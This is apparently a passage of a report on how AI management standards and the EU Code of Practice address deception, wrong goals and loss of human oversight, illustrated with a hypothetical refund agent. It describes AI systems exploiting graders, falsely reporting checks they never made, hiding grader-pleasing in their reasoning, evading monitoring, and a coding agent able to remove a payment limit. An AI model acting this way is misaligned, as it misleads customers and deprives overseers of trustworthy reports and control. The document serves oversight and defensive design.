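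Training can also have effects far outside the task it was meant for. Højmark et al. cite 2025 work by MacDiarmid et al. and Wang et al., who found that models trained to exploit flaws in their graders also misbehaved more on prompts unlike those in the training. In their own tests, Højmark et al. compared the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained in this way. On tasks that weren't part of that training, the average shift towards the grader's preference grew from 33 to 86 percentage points. Telling a model during training that the exploit is acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, reduces the side effects, but Dubiński et al. found in 2026 that the method can still lead to undesirable behaviour elsewhere.

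For a developer, this matters most under clause 8.1 of ISO/IEC 42001, which covers planned and unintended changes. Suppose the refund agent's developer pays the laboratory to train the model further on 2,000 conversations, rewarding it for closing cases quickly. The developer would test whether cases now close faster. The research suggests that it should also retest honesty and fairness, even though the training data concerned neither. The clause requires the developer to review the consequences of unintended changes, but the developer can review only the changes that someone has noticed.

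A small developer also can't repeat the o3 experiment in full, because only the laboratory has the earlier versions of its model. The developer can only ask whether the laboratory has run such a test and what the results were.

### An honesty requirement that checks the agent's account

The refund agent's original honesty requirement was "The agent tells customers and staff truthfully which checks it has made." The requirement was sound, but support staff tested it only by reading the replies, and they couldn't tell from those whether the agent had skipped the warehouse check.

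The developer starts with the 90 replies it had set aside because the agent claimed to have checked with the warehouse. It compares each one with the warehouse system's record of queries and finds a matching query for 83 and none for 7. Nobody can tell whether those seven were deception or a phrase the model had picked up from human support staff. The distinction doesn't matter for the requirement, because the customer received a false report either way.

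| Field | Original entry | Rewritten entry |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical value requirement | The agent tells customers and staff truthfully which checks it has made | Whenever the agent states that it has checked, confirmed or paid something, a record shows that it did so in the same case, before making the statement |
| Source of evidence | The agent's replies and log entries | Records made by the warehouse and payment systems, which the agent can't change |
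| When tested | 600 replies, once | Every test and every real case |
| Threshold | No false statement noticed | No statement without a matching record reaches a customer or the case log |
| If it fails | Correct the prompt | Hold the message and pass the case to staff |
| Check on the test | None | Staff reread 200 random messages a month for claims the software missed |

The most important change is in the second row. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that a developer who treats an AI system as a possible adversary should not trust its outputs, its reasoning or the transcripts of its work, and should protect the systems that record them like any other critical security component. The developer therefore can't rely on the agent's own case log as evidence that the log is true.

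Human readers need this help. When peralice's graders marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, peralice read the model's explanations and at first suspected bugs in the graders. Only a comparison with the code revealed that the explanations gave slightly but materially different numbers from those the code used.

Checking every real case also avoids the problem of agents recognising tests, for this one behaviour, because an agent that behaves well only when checked would have to behave well all the time. The method should work reasonably well today, since Rein considers current systems still relatively bad at hiding what they have done. It may become less reliable, however. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in pre-release tests of frontier models that many of the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving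 agent are weakening, some faster than expected.

The rewritten requirement would still miss several things:

- *Empty checks.* The agent can query the warehouse, ignore the answer and truthfully report that it checked. If the developer later rewards the model for having matching records, it may learn to send a pointless query before every claim.
- *Selective reports.* The agent can mention the warehouse record that counts against a customer and leave out the courier's record that supports them.
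- *False reasons.* If the agent writes that it refused a claim because the photo was blurry, there is no outside record of its reasons. Reading the model's reasoning helps only partly. In Højmark and colleagues' reward-seeking tests, two versions of o3 discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39–42%.
- *Indirect wording.* The software that looks for claims may recognise "I checked the warehouse" but overlook "there's no sign of it at the warehouse".

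The developer can reduce the first problem by having the warehouse system copy its answer into the case log, where staff can check whether the decision fits. This method can't find a wrong goal, because an agent that refunds whoever sounds upset still meets the rewritten requirement if it accurately records every lookup. To catch that agent, someone has to sample paid claims, including ones nobody complained about, and work out which customers were owed the money.

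## Whether the requirements keep people able to oversee and stop a system

Tests before release can miss deception and wrong goals, so a developer also depends on people noticing trouble while the system is running. Those people have to see what the system does, understand it, and intervene in time, and the intervention has to work. ISO/IEC 42001 helps most with seeing what the system does. For the other tasks it sets only general duties, and a developer can ignore the more detailed documents and still be certified.

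Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets similar tasks for people who oversee high-risk systems. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), they should understand a system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, override it when necessary, and be able to halt it in a safe state, for instance with a stop button. Article 14 probably doesn't cover the refund agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists customer-service agents that process refunds under the Act's transparency rules, and treats them as high-risk only if they feed into decisions about credit or insurance.

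### Seeing and understanding what the system does

The ISO/IEC 42001 controls on monitoring and event logs require a developer to collect information, but they don't specify what information or who looks at it. The standard defines monitoring as "determining the status of a system, a process or an activity", so a dashboard qualifies even if nobody who reads it has the authority to act.

IEEE 7001 is more specific. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which covers chatbots as well as robots and identifies five groups who need transparency: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the published standard also has five levels for each group, from minimally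 acceptable to stringent.

The scale for accident investigators is the most useful for oversight. The middle column below follows the draft's simplified version for robots, and the last column adapts it to the refund agent.

| Level | What a robot needs | What the refund agent would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A recording of the situation around an accident | Saved chats that staff can replay |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements | A time-stamped log of messages, lookups, replies and payments |
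| 3 | A log in a standard format that also includes high-level decisions | The same, plus each decision to pay, refuse or pass on a case |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | The reason for each decision |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log | A viewer that shows each case as a timeline |

Level 4 is difficult to meet with a language model. Suppose the agent refuses a refund for a broken mug. A level 3 log shows that a photo arrived at 14:02 and that the agent refused at 14:03. A level 4 log also shows why it refused. If a programmer had written the decision rules, the log could record which rule applied. A language model can write down a reason, but no outside record confirms it.

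The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information that is "honest", so an invented reason would not qualify as transparency. The developer can instead log the form and the delivery record that the deciding step received, which at least shows what the decision could have depended on. A careful developer would claim level 3 and describe these extra records separately. Winfield and colleagues accept that some of the higher levels need techniques nobody has developed yet. The working group wanted to push designers beyond current practice.

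The minimum is much easier to meet. Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, and a manual is enough to reach level 1 for a robot's users. A developer could therefore comply by explaining the agent well to customers, even if the shop's staff have no usable log. Winfield and colleagues say it is misleading to state only that a system complies, and they want developers to report the level for every group.

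More explanation doesn't always improve oversight. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people overconfident in a model. A reviewer who reads a fluent explanation for every refusal may check the photos less often.

### Intervening in time, with effect

The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), most directly addresses the problem of stopping a system. Under it, a controllable system must be able to represent its state to a controller well enough for the controller to act, and to accept and execute the controller's instructions. The specification calls the places where someone can apply control "control points". A switch on the refund agent's payment tool is an example.

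Handing over control takes time and effort. If staff suspend the agent, they first have to find out which cases are half finished and which customers already expect money. The introduction to the ISO/IEC specification describes a handover within reasonable time limits as the ideal, and the specification covers how to estimate the time and effort involved. A developer that made this estimate might find that its stop switch works instantly but that nobody could take over the work for two hours.

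The specification also separates safety from correct operation. A credit system that wrongly blocks a loan has failed, but it hasn't necessarily entered an unsafe state. An agent can also be in an unsafe state while working exactly as specified, for example when it pays fraudsters. ISO/IEC add that with deep learning, unidentified states "can always exist". Developers therefore can't prepare a separate response to every dangerous state and need a stop that works in states they didn't anticipate.

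IEEE 7009 concerns mechanisms that make a system fail safely, which may work without a person. Ken Wallace, who chairs its working group, calls it a "requirement-based framework" in *A Brief Introduction To The Evidence Base*. The group's evidence base contains 505 sources, mostly systematic reviews. Its search terms include variants of "anomaly", "detect", "recover" and "self", but none on deception, human oversight or shutdown. The terms and sources are only weak evidence of the standard's content, because Wallace warns that the terms did not limit the group's reading and that a listed source may not have influenced the text.

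A follow-on standard, P7009.1, would deal more directly with intervention. Its title refers to "Interventions in the Event of Anomalous Behavior". IEEE authorised the project in November 2024, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists it as forthcoming.

ISO and IEC are also preparing ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). According to its catalogue entry, the draft extends TS 8200, and the ballot on it opened on 24 November 2025. The public comment period in Germany ended on 16 February 2026. As guidance, it would add no requirements. Nannini and colleagues also object that the draft assumes a system which presents separate outputs to a human reviewer. This assumption is a poor fit for an agent that takes fifteen small steps before paying a refund, and a worse one for several agents that pass work to one another.

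ISO/IEC 38507 gives guidance to boards of directors. Unified Compliance quotes its advice that the governing body "should" make sure oversight arrangements suit the risks. ISO/IEC 42001 refers to it only in notes. A European standard on human oversight is in draft, and BSI opened it for comment in July (*BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

### How far the text reaches each task

The table applies the three grades to each task, with "general duty" again short for "covered by a general duty".

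| Document | See | Understand | Intervene in time | Take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, clauses 4–10 | General duty, through monitoring | General duty, through staff competence | General duty, through the impact assessment | General duty, through checks on whether measures work |
| ISO/IEC 42001, Annex A | Named in the controls on monitoring and logs, unless excluded | General duty, through documentation for users, unless excluded | Not required | Not required |
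| IEEE 7001 | Named, at the level the developer chooses | Named, at the level the developer chooses | Not required | Not required |
| IEEE 7009 | General duty | Not required | General duty | Named, as fail-safe mechanisms |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Named in the conditions for controllability | General duty | Named in the introduction | Named in the conditions for controllability |

The general duty in the last column of the first row comes from clause 6.1.1, which requires an organisation to plan how it will evaluate whether its actions on risk are effective. A developer that lists a stop switch as a control should therefore have to check that the switch works. A note to the definition of "control" states that controls may not have their intended effect.

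Annex A also has controls on the responsible use of AI systems. The guidance in Annex B suggests human reviewers with the authority to override the system, but a developer only has to consider guidance. Under IEEE 7000, oversight depends on what stakeholders raise. The refund agent's register includes accountability because support staff asked for it. Under that entry, a named person can reverse a decision, but nobody at the workshop asked who could stop the whole agent.

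A developer could therefore conform to ISO/IEC 42001 even if staff read the logs only once a week and only one employee could use the stop switch. Its impact assessment would have to cover runaway payments, as any competent assessment of an agent with a payment tool would, but its managers could then accept the risk.

### The ISO/IEC 22989 scale of autonomy

ISO/IEC 22989, which defines terms used in ISO/IEC 42001, grades systems by how much they do without outside help. The scale starts at level 0, no automation, and rises through assistance (1), partial automation (2), conditional automation (3) and high automation (4). At level 5, full automation, the system performs its entire mission without intervention. At level 6, autonomy, the system can change its own goals or its intended domain of use without outside control or oversight. The refund agent is at about level 4 because it finishes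 most cases alone and passes the rest to staff.

The scale doesn't measure how easy a system is to stop. A fully automated agent with a tested off switch on its payment tool may be easier to stop than a less automated one whose only supervisor is on leave.

In a footnote, Nannini and colleagues place the level 6 capability in "the domain of science fiction". Elsewhere they describe agents that might combine their tools to go beyond their documented uses, or develop strategies to get around oversight, which they class as behavioural drift. Drift differs from level 6 because a drifting agent hasn't necessarily chosen a new goal, and people may still be able to switch it off. Even so, "science fiction" seems too dismissive when they also describe a partial version of the capability as a present compliance problem. A developer who sets level 6 aside as fiction may not look for an agent that has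 gradually started doing work nobody assigned to it.

### People who stop watching and systems that avoid being watched

People lose oversight of a system when they have too many cases, get used to approving whatever it suggests, or can't respond as fast as it acts. The Cruise robotaxi, for example, finished its manoeuvre before remote staff could intervene. The standards address this kind of failure fairly well. ISO/IEC 42001 requires assigned responsibilities and competent staff, and TS 8200 covers uncertainty on the human side of a handover. Neither sets how many cases one person may supervise, but an auditor who interviews a tired reviewer can cite these requirements.

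Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis by Fink, which warns that a human overseer may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they had no realistic way to prevent. A company benefits from this arrangement even if the overseer never catches a problem.

The system's own behaviour can also weaken oversight, and the standards cover this much less. TS 8200 defines an "out of control state" as one in which a system cannot listen for or execute feasible instructions. It lists interrupted communication, defects, limited resources and security as possible causes, though ISO/IEC present the list as incomplete. An agent that receives an instruction it could follow but ignores it doesn't fit the definition. An agent that writes false log entries can appear to meet the condition of representing its state to a controller.

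Nannini and colleagues describe two ways training could produce an agent that evades oversight. The text a language model learns from contains many examples of people and organisations avoiding scrutiny, and the model may reproduce the pattern. Reinforcement learning may also reward evasion, either directly or because avoiding a human or automated check helps the model score well on something else. For instance, if training rewards the refund agent for closing cases and every case it passes to staff stays open, it may learn to describe doubtful cases as clear ones without anyone intending it to.

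They conclude that such an agent might evade oversight even when its prompt clearly forbids it, so the limits have to be outside the model. In their example, an agent that summarises emails has read-only access to the mailbox, so it can't delete anything, whatever its prompt contains.

The conclusion is stronger than the evidence about how often this happens. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey as showing that agents trained by reinforcement learning have evaded monitoring and misreported their own state, but they give no rate for agents in ordinary use. They also cite red-team tests in which deployed agents sometimes exceeded their permissions. A developer doesn't need a precise rate to justify a restriction that takes an afternoon to implement, but would need one to decide whether a person should approve every action.

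TS 8200 can support the same design. It treats a controllable AI system as two systems, one that does the AI work and one that provides control. A developer who takes this literally will put the stop switch and the log in software that the model can't change. But the specification says the "controller" may be a human or "another external agent", so it could be a second AI system. That may be the only way to check every action of a busy agent, but the two systems could miss the same problems, particularly if they use the same underlying model.

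### One reviewer and 10,000 actions a day

The refund agent now takes 10,000 actions a day, counting every lookup, reply, log entry and payment. It handles about 670 claims a day, so each claim takes about 15 actions. At 2.4 minutes per action, one reviewer can check 200 actions in an eight-hour day, or 2% of the total. Checking every action would take 50 reviewers.

If the reviewer picks actions at random, the chance of missing any particular one is 98%. If an error occurs *k* times a day, the chance of seeing it at least once that day is about 1 − 0.98ᵏ.

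| Times the error occurs in a day | Chance that the reviewer sees one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 150 | 95% |

About 50 errors occur for every one that appears in the sample, however quickly they accumulate, so an error that happens once a day goes unseen for 50 days on average. That delay is acceptable for clumsy greetings but much less acceptable for refunds to fraudsters.

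These figures also assume that the reviewer recognises every error. A reviewer who has approved thousands of correct actions might notice only half, which would cut the chance of catching an error that occurs ten times a day from 18% to about 10%. If the agent's false statements look exactly like true ones, the chance is close to zero for any sample size.

Some errors appear only when someone compares two actions. Suppose the warehouse reports that no parcel arrived, and the agent writes in the case log that it did. Each action looks normal by itself, and the chance that a random sample of 200 actions contains both is 0.04%. The developer therefore has the reviewer read whole cases, about 13 a day. This is still 2% of the cases, but the reviewer sees all the actions in each one, so they are about fifty times as likely to see both the report and the log entry.

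Reviewing cases the next day doesn't recover money the agent has already paid. Nannini and colleagues distinguish reviewing actions afterwards, intervening while they happen, and monitoring the system continuously. They consider later review insufficient for irreversible actions such as payments if it leaves an unacceptable risk, and suggest confirmation before high-impact actions. They also suggest pausing only the steps that depend on the confirmation, so the rest of the work can continue.

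The developer applies this to the 40 or so refunds a day above €100. Each waits for the reviewer's approval while the agent tells the customer about the delay and continues with other cases. The reviewer still has time to check 160 other actions, or about 11 whole cases. The chance of seeing an error that occurs in ten of the remaining cases drops from 18% to about 15%, a small loss in return for checking every large refund.

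The payment tool also pauses after 100 refunds in an hour, about twice the number in a busy hour, and only a person can restart it. Since larger refunds need approval, the agent can pay out at most €10,000 without approval before the pause, even if nobody is awake. The limit wouldn't stop an agent that made 90 wrong payments an hour, but the reviewer would almost certainly find one of them the next day. Small, rare errors are still likely to get through.

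| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| See | Staff read a sample of the agent's own log on Mondays | The reviewer reads whole cases daily, with records from the warehouse and payment systems |
| Understand | The log gives only amounts | Each case shows the form, the delivery record and the decision |
| Intervene in time | Every refund goes out at once; one person can suspend payments | Large refunds wait; the tool pauses itself; three people can suspend payments |
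| Take effect | Nobody has tried the switch | Staff test the switch every month |

In the first test, a support worker turned the payment tool off and 30 refunds went out anyway, because they were already in a queue at the payment company. The switch had worked as its programmer intended. The developer changed it to cancel queued refunds as well, and staff confirmed in the next test that this worked.

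### Internal use of unreleased models

ISO/IEC 42001 can cover a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research and engineering. The standard applies to organisations that use AI as well as those that provide it. Clause 6.1.4 requires a process for assessing the possible consequences of "the development, provision or use of AI systems", and a laboratory whose engineers work with an unreleased model is both developing and using it. The control on event logs would also apply, because the model is in use.

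The laboratory decides whether its management system includes that work, because it sets the scope under clause 4.3. If the management system covers only part of a company, "organization" means that part and "top management" means the people who run it. A product division could therefore conform fully while researchers elsewhere in the company used a stronger model outside the management system. An auditor could ask how the company had considered this, but the clause doesn't require the riskiest AI system to be in scope.

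The scope of the management system matters most for a model that a company considers too dangerous to release. A company might decide not to sell its strongest model because it proved hard to control in internal tests. If the management system covers only products, the certificate does not cover that model, even though engineers still use it every day.

Keeping the model internal protects customers from it, but the people who work with it still need to see what it does and be able to stop it. An internal model may also have access to the laboratory's code, so a failure could affect later products.

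Whether the other documents are applied to an internal model depends on the company's choice. TS 8200 applies to organisations developing and using AI throughout a system's life, so a laboratory could use it for an internal model, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not require this. IEEE 7001 and IEEE 7009 are also voluntary. An unreleased model has no customers who could demand conformity by contract, as they can for a product.

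The refund agent's developer has a small version of this problem. Its certificate doesn't cover its engineers' coding agents, one of which can edit the payment tool. That agent could remove the hourly limit while fixing an unrelated fault, leaving the tool with no automatic pause. The developer decides to include the coding agents in its management system before the next surveillance audit. In the meantime, it moves the limit into the payment company's settings, which only two employees can change.

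## Adding requirements for frontier AI risks

A developer can probably pass an ISO/IEC 42001 audit without looking for deception, wrong goals or loss of oversight. If it wants its staff to look for these, it has to add its own requirements. It can take most of them from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the safety frameworks of the largest AI companies, and a California law about such frameworks. All three concern companies that train frontier models, so the refund agent's developer would adopt the requirements voluntarily, though the laboratory that supplies its model may already have to follow them.

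### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission published the Code in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to meet the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. The safety chapter (reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) covers only models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk once a model's training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed the chapter would affect about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

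A company that signs the Code has to assess four risks for every covered model: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Code describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes it lists include deception, misalignment with human intent and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

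Signatories also have to consider a model's "propensities", or what it tends to do. These include "misalignment with human intent" and a "tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways (e.g. to manipulate or deceive)". The glossary defines deception as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others", which doesn't require the model to have a goal. An agent that regularly and falsely claims to have checked the warehouse would meet this definition even if it had only picked up the phrase from support staff.

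The Code therefore names deception and loss of control in provisions that commit signatories to act. It doesn't use the word "misgeneralization", but a model that has learned the wrong goal is misaligned with human intent.

Signatories still write their own criteria for acceptable risk, as they would under ISO/IEC 42001, but they must justify the criteria to the EU's AI Office, make their risk levels measurable and leave a safety margin. They may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they find its risks acceptable. The full assessment is due before release. Companies can rely on lighter tests during development, so a model that is never released may get less scrutiny than one on sale.

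### Safety frameworks and California's SB 53

Several companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. A typical framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability (helping someone build a biological weapon, for example) at which a model needs extra safeguards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards on risk management. Meta linked its thresholds to decisions about whether to stop development, withhold a model or release it. Microsoft looked for early signs of a dangerous capability and ran a deeper assessment if it found any.

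The Oxford-led comparison found that the frameworks mostly assess a fixed list of risks and rarely explain why a threshold was chosen or how a test score translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. In aviation, by contrast, the limit is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. It also found that the standards call for justified criteria and a systematic search for risks, but rarely include outside testing of a model or early-warning signs that trigger a deeper assessment.

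These findings are limited because the comparison excluded ISO/IEC 42001 to focus on risk standards such as ISO/IEC 23894, and it covered the 2025 versions of the frameworks. Companies may also have justified their thresholds in internal documents.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2025) to publish a framework. The law deals with catastrophic risks, which Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* summarises as more than fifty deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage. The legislature listed "loss of control" among its concerns (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The framework must also assess catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's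 SB 53*).

Summaries of the law differ on what it says about standards. According to Brookings, frameworks "must show alignment" with national and international standards. The legislative digest published by CalMatters describes a weaker requirement, under which a company explains how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". On that wording, a company doesn't have to conform to any particular standard. It could cite ISO/IEC 42001 without telling readers much about whether the company looks for deception.

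### Why ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't meet the AI Act's quality-management duty

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. ISO/IEC 42001 creates no legal presumption of conformity, and it "does not cover all quality management requirements of the AI Act", according to a December 2025 newsletter from the European standards committee on AI, quoted by Nannini and colleagues. EN 18286 is intended to cover them all.

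ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad, while the AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. Suppose a bank's credit system wrongly rejects 2% of applicants. Under the ISO/IEC 42001 definition, the bank could record a small loss of business, or even a gain if the system also rejects people who would have defaulted. Under the AI Act's definition, each wrongly rejected applicant may have suffered harm, whatever the effect on the bank.

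Nannini and colleagues conclude that ISO/IEC 42001 addresses risk to the organisation, while EN 18286 addresses risk to people outside it. This distinction is useful but slightly overstated, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess consequences for individuals and societies. In the text published by ISO/IEC, a note to clause 6.1.1 lets an organisation adopt another definition of risk, such as the harm-based one in ISO/IEC Guide 51. A bank could therefore run its ISO/IEC 42001 system using a similar definition of risk to the AI Act's. It would still need to meet Article 17 of the Act separately, and its certificate wouldn't necessarily show which definition it had chosen.

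Companies have time to sort this out because EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems, as Dhiman reports. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover.

### Standards in preparation

Committees are working on more specific documents, but most of them are at an early stage.

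| Document | Subject | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 (prEN 18286 as a draft) | Quality management for high-risk AI | CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management for high-risk AI | Working draft in early 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Testing generative AI | Proposal before the ISO/IEC committee in April 2026 |
| INCITS 594202x | Managing risks unique to frontier AI | Call for participants in June 2026 |

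The two European documents cover systems in high-risk uses, whereas the Code covers the models those systems are built on. Unlike clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, prEN 18228 would require a provider to consider how autonomous its system is. Early in 2026, the drafters still had to work through more than 400 requests for reconsideration, according to Nannini and colleagues.

Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, which would standardise benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard is meant to make results easier to reproduce and compare. That would help a shop choose between two refund agents, but the shop would still have to decide how many false reports are too many. ISO standards usually take several years to finish.

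The INCITS project comes closest to a standard for frontier AI. INCITS is a US developer of information technology standards, accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a planned framework for "the full risk management lifecycle". The announcement gives cybersecurity and biological threats as examples but doesn't mention deception or loss of control, so the finished standard may not cover them.

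Drafting more requirements won't solve every problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, by Ziosi and colleagues, reviews the literature on each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and finds that existing AI risk standards mainly address narrow systems, which perform one kind of task. These standards start from a system's intended use, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use. Methods for anticipating misuse are immature, and most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

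The review sorts the open problems into three types. Some exist because scientists disagree, some because frontier AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and some because companies don't do what experts already agree on. The review proposes no solutions. It shares authors with the Oxford comparison and with Nannini and colleagues' study, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

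### Five additions to the refund agent's management system

The laboratory gives a month's notice that it will replace the model behind the refund agent. In the same month, the shop's main courier replaces its online delivery records with an AI agent that answers questions about parcels. The refund agent's developer uses the month to add five things to its management system.

#### New risk sources

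Clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 covers risks to the organisation's AI objectives, so the developer first adds an objective under clause 6.2 that staff can rely on the agent's reports and can stop the agent. False reports then belong in the risk register because they threaten that objective.

The developer then goes through the Code's list of propensities. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue for general-purpose AI, offers more entries. Most don't apply to a shop. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Campos, Papadatos and colleagues advise developers to leave out a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply, and to record why. The developer keeps "mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models/systems" because its agent will soon be communicating with the courier's agent.

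#### Tests for tendencies

A capability test measures whether a model can do something, and a tendency test measures how often it does so without being asked. The new model writes a convincing false log entry every time it is told to, as any good language model would, so this result gives the developer almost no information about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

The developer therefore replays 400 old cases with the warehouse lookup switched off. In 12 of them (3%), the agent still reports having done the lookup. The developer can include this test under control A.6.2.4, which covers verification and validation. Clause 9.1 calls for "valid results", which is a reason to keep the cases realistic.

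The Code requires evaluations of both capabilities and tendencies, with techniques that reduce the risk of the model deceiving its testers. But it lets companies define their risk levels by capability alone. This is understandable, because showing that a model can't do something is easier than showing that it won't. As models improve, though, they will be able to do more dangerous things, and companies will have to rely more on evidence about tendencies.

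#### A stop rule fixed beforehand

Campos and colleagues recommend setting thresholds in pairs, so that if a measure of risk reaches one level, a measure of the safeguards has to reach another. A tolerance, the most risk the company will accept, connects the two.

The refund agent's safeguard is software that compares the agent's statements with outside records, but it misses some wordings. The developer decides that a false report may get past the software in at most one of every 10,000 cases where a lookup fails. In those cases, the rate of false reports multiplied by the share that the software misses must therefore be at most 0.01%.

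| False reports in the tendency test | Share the software must catch | Planted false reports it must catch without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 95% | 60 |
| 1% | 99% | 300 |
| 5% | 99.8% | 1,500 |

The last column gives the number of tests needed for 95% confidence. Twelve false reports in 400 cases are compatible with a true rate of almost 5%, so the developer uses the bottom row as a safety margin. The software misses 4 of the 1,500 planted reports, so under the rule the new model may draft replies, but staff have to check and send them. Two weeks later, the improved software catches all 1,500 reports in a fresh set.

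The developer can record the tolerance as a risk criterion under Clause 6.1.1, and the consequence of exceeding it in the control on deployment. Management signed both before anyone had seen a result. Since ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation revise its criteria, the developer adds a rule that nobody may change this criterion while a release is pending.

#### Outside assessors with access

A company can add outside testing to its Statement of Applicability as an extra control under clause 6.1.3. The Code shows what that control might contain. Signatories have to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed or a proper search finds nobody suitable. They must give the evaluators the time and access they need, including, where appropriate, access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, 20 working days counts as enough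 time for most evaluations. After release, signatories also have to give outside evaluators access, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 working days.

This is more than METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's misalignment claims from the company's own report. A 20-day visit could still miss what happens between releases. Assessors embedded in the company for months could more easily check some of the claims that Apollo Research wants developers to support, such as that a model never attempted subversion during internal use.

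The refund agent's developer pays two outside testers for 20 working days and gives them a copy of the agent and its records, but no list of failures to look for. They find that the agent asks the courier's agent whether a parcel arrived, gets the answer "delivered", and truthfully reports that it checked, although neither agent has looked at a delivery scan. The developer now accepts only the scan itself as a record of delivery. The testers can't examine how the laboratory trained the model, so the developer asks the laboratory for its evaluators' published findings.

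#### A trigger for reassessment

The developer has to decide which changes are significant enough to require new assessments under clauses 8.2 and 8.4. It borrows a list from the Code:

- further training, or a new version of the model
- new tools or permissions
- a change in how people use the system or in what it connects to
- a serious incident or a near miss
- research that casts doubt on earlier tests

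For deliberate changes, the Code requires the new assessment before release. The courier's switch to an AI agent shows why the third item matters. The developer's own software had not changed, so its staff might not have reassessed anything without the list.

#### What the clauses would otherwise allow

| Addition | Where it fits in ISO/IEC 42001 | What a developer could do without it |
|---|---|---|
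| New risk sources | Clauses 6.2 and 6.1.2 | Keep a register that never mentions false reports |
| Tendency tests | Control A.6.2.4 and clause 9.1 | Test only accuracy and tone |
| Stop rule | Clause 6.1.1 and the control on deployment | Loosen the limit after a bad result |
| Outside assessors | Clause 6.1.3, as an extra control | Have no outsider test the agent |
| Reassessment trigger | Clauses 8.2 and 8.4 | Argue about each change after it happens |

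A team using IEEE 7000 can record the same material in its Value Register, listing the tendency as a threat to honesty and the tolerance as a threshold. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample document based mainly on the Code, contains wording that any company may copy.

Writing the additions down also lets internal auditors check them, since internal audits cover an organisation's own rules as well as the standard. If the developer had released the new model despite the four misses, an auditor could have raised a nonconformity, which would have been very hard under the standard's wording alone.

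### Three views on what to do about the standards

Some people think the existing process standards are enough if companies use them well. The refund agent's developer fitted all five additions into existing clauses. Companies can do the same today, while a new standard might take years. The Code allows signatories to rely on international standards where these cover its provisions, so one set of records can serve several purposes. The Oxford comparison also suggests that frontier developers could learn from ordinary risk management, particularly how to justify their thresholds.

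The weakness of this view is the condition "if companies use them well". The refund agent's developer already wanted to find these failures, but a less careful competitor could skip all five additions and still get the same certificate.

Others want new standards written for frontier AI. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told ANSI that the INCITS standard will ensure that risk management "keeps pace with the technology itself". A specific standard could make stop rules and outside testing compulsory for anyone who claims conformity. It would also strengthen SB 53's reference to standards, because companies that now cite a general standard could cite a more demanding one. The main danger is that the companies with the most expertise also have the most to lose from strict wording. A weak standard could be worse than none if regulators accepted it as proof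 of care.

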